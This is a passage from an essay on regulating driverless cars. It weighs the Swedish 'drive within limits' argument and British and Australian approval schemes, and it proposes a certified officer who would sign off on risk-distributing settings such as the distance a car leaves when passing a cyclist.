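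The Commission also relied on a 2016 paper by the Swedish researchers Rolf Johansson and Jonas Nilsson. They argue that a car can almost always avoid a dilemma if it can assess the limits of its abilities and drives within them. For example, if it couldn't stop for a child who stepped out from behind a parked car, it was going too fast.

Rafiee and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every hazard. They imagine a child stepping out in front of a car that has a motorcyclist close behind it. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist hits it and dies. Otherwise, the car hits the child. They compare planning for such cases to buying insurance, which people do without expecting a fire. They also warn that a car designed to stop whenever it is unsure would confuse everyone around it.

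Their example is imperfect because the motorcyclist is following too closely and a car could rarely predict with certainty that braking would kill him. But their broader claim, that a company can't define safety without deciding how much harm is acceptable, holds even if no car ever faces such a dilemma.

On a street lined with parked cars, following the Swedish advice could require very low speeds. With half a second's delay and the braking assumed earlier for a dry road, a car can stop within 10 metres from about 32 km/h, within 5 metres from 20 km/h and within 2 metres from 10 km/h. To be able to stop for a child who steps out 2 metres ahead, it would have to drive down every such street at 10 km/h, and 500 metres would take about three minutes instead of one. Somebody must decide which children the car will be able to stop for. Johansson and Nilsson have replaced a crash setting with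 a driving-style setting, which is probably an improvement, but choosing the setting is just as much an ethical decision.

The Commission was right that a vague heading called "ethics" might lead companies to write only about their good intentions. But it could have asked for specifics, such as how the company chose its vehicles' speed beside parked cars and who bears the remaining risk. Rafiee and colleagues want companies to disclose their priorities and show that they treat people fairly, even before people agree on the right answers. They would involve ethicists and the public, but they don't propose a qualification for the staff who choose the settings.

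By 2024 the 11 criteria were part of the framework for supplying new vehicles in Australia, and the federal transport department was adding them to the national design rules. Australia's governments have been planning a national Automated Vehicle Safety Law, which would make the company responsible for safety throughout a car's life and put duties on its senior executives. The federal government consulted on it in 2024, when it aimed to have the new framework in place by 2026. This continuing duty would bring Australia closer to Britain, but a company could meet it and still favour its passengers when distributing risk.

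### What company approval can and can't reach

Approving companies has the advantage of covering the employees who choose the settings, whom a test for passengers would miss. Britain's Act also gives the government strong powers to investigate what those employees did. The minister can demand documents and require the company to produce a particular employee, or someone from a particular group of employees, for questioning. For example, the minister could have the engineer who set the weight for cyclists' safety explain that number.

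A company commits a crime if it gives false information relevant to safety or withholds such information when the law requires it. An individual can go to prison for up to five years, or up to 14 if the offence hid a danger that then killed or seriously injured someone. The Act allows the government to make each company nominate a manager responsible for the information it supplies. If the company breaks these rules, the manager is guilty too, unless they took all reasonable precautions.

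This manager is responsible only for the accuracy of the information. If a company's cars pass cyclists at 1.5 metres to save time and the company says so honestly, he has done his job, even if the setting is unwise. The Act doesn't require a test of anyone's moral understanding either. "Capable" means able to meet the regulator's requirements, and a company can have good repute and plenty of money without employing anyone who has thought about what it owes cyclists.

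The company also still has a commercial interest in the choice. Suppose that leaving 2.0 metres instead of 1.5 adds an average of three seconds per pass, because the car has to wait for a longer gap in the traffic. Over 26 million passes a year, a fleet would lose nearly 22,000 hours of car time. If each hour brings in £30, the wider gap costs about £650,000. On the invented collision rates used earlier, 1.5 metres also does the least total harm, so the company could defend it on moral grounds even if it had considered only the money. An official who saw only the chosen distance could not tell whether the company had picked it to reduce harm or to make more money. But if 2.0 metres had done less harm, a company that cared only about time would still have chosen 1.5.

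### A signature for every preference

Some respondents to the British call for evidence complained that the scheme relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, and compared it unfavourably with medicines regulation. One part of that system would be worth copying. A British medicines manufacturer can't release a batch until a Qualified Person has certified it. She normally has a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and at least two years' relevant experience, and assessors from the professional bodies interview her before she becomes eligible. The manufacturer's licence names her, and she enters each certificate in a register that inspectors can read. She can lose the right to do the job if she neglects it.

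A carmaker could need a similar person's signature before it released any setting that moved risk from one group to another. Her entry for passing cyclists, on the invented figures, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist in a town |
| Alternative considered | 2.0 metres |
| Effect on safety, compared with the alternative | 26 more collisions with cyclists a year, 52 fewer with oncoming cars |
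| Effect on the company | Saves about 22,000 hours of car time a year |
| Reason she would give the cyclist | The extra room would endanger people in oncoming cars more than it would protect you |

She could qualify by taking an exam on traffic risk and submitting a portfolio of reasoned decisions, like the one suggested for certified ethics consultants. She wouldn't need a driving licence. If a product manager wanted 1.5 metres only to save time, he would have to persuade her. She could refuse, and the regulator would later read her reasons.

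A Qualified Person for medicines checks each batch against a specification that the regulator has already approved, but no regulator has specified how much a cyclist's safety should count against a motorist's. Without limits set by Parliament or the regulator, a person doing the equivalent job for driverless cars would be imposing her own values on everyone who uses the road, and being certified doesn't give her the right to do that. Within such limits, her job would be to choose carefully and give honest reasons.

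She would also depend on the company for her salary, as most Qualified Persons do. A professional body that could strike her off would give her some reason to resist pressure, and a confidential line to the regulator would help. The company might use her as a scapegoat after a crash, so her signature should add to the company's responsibility instead of replacing it.

Software that learns to drive from examples may have no explicit number for her to sign. Wayve, a British company testing cars in London, builds its system largely this way. With such software, she would have to certify measured behaviour, such as how much room the car left cyclists in 10,000 simulated passes, and check it again after each update that changed the results.

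Britain could probably introduce the role without a new Act. Ministers can already decide what a company must do to become and remain an authorised self-driving entity, and they have not yet written most of those requirements. Requiring a signature now would be easier than demanding one from companies whose cars were already on the road.
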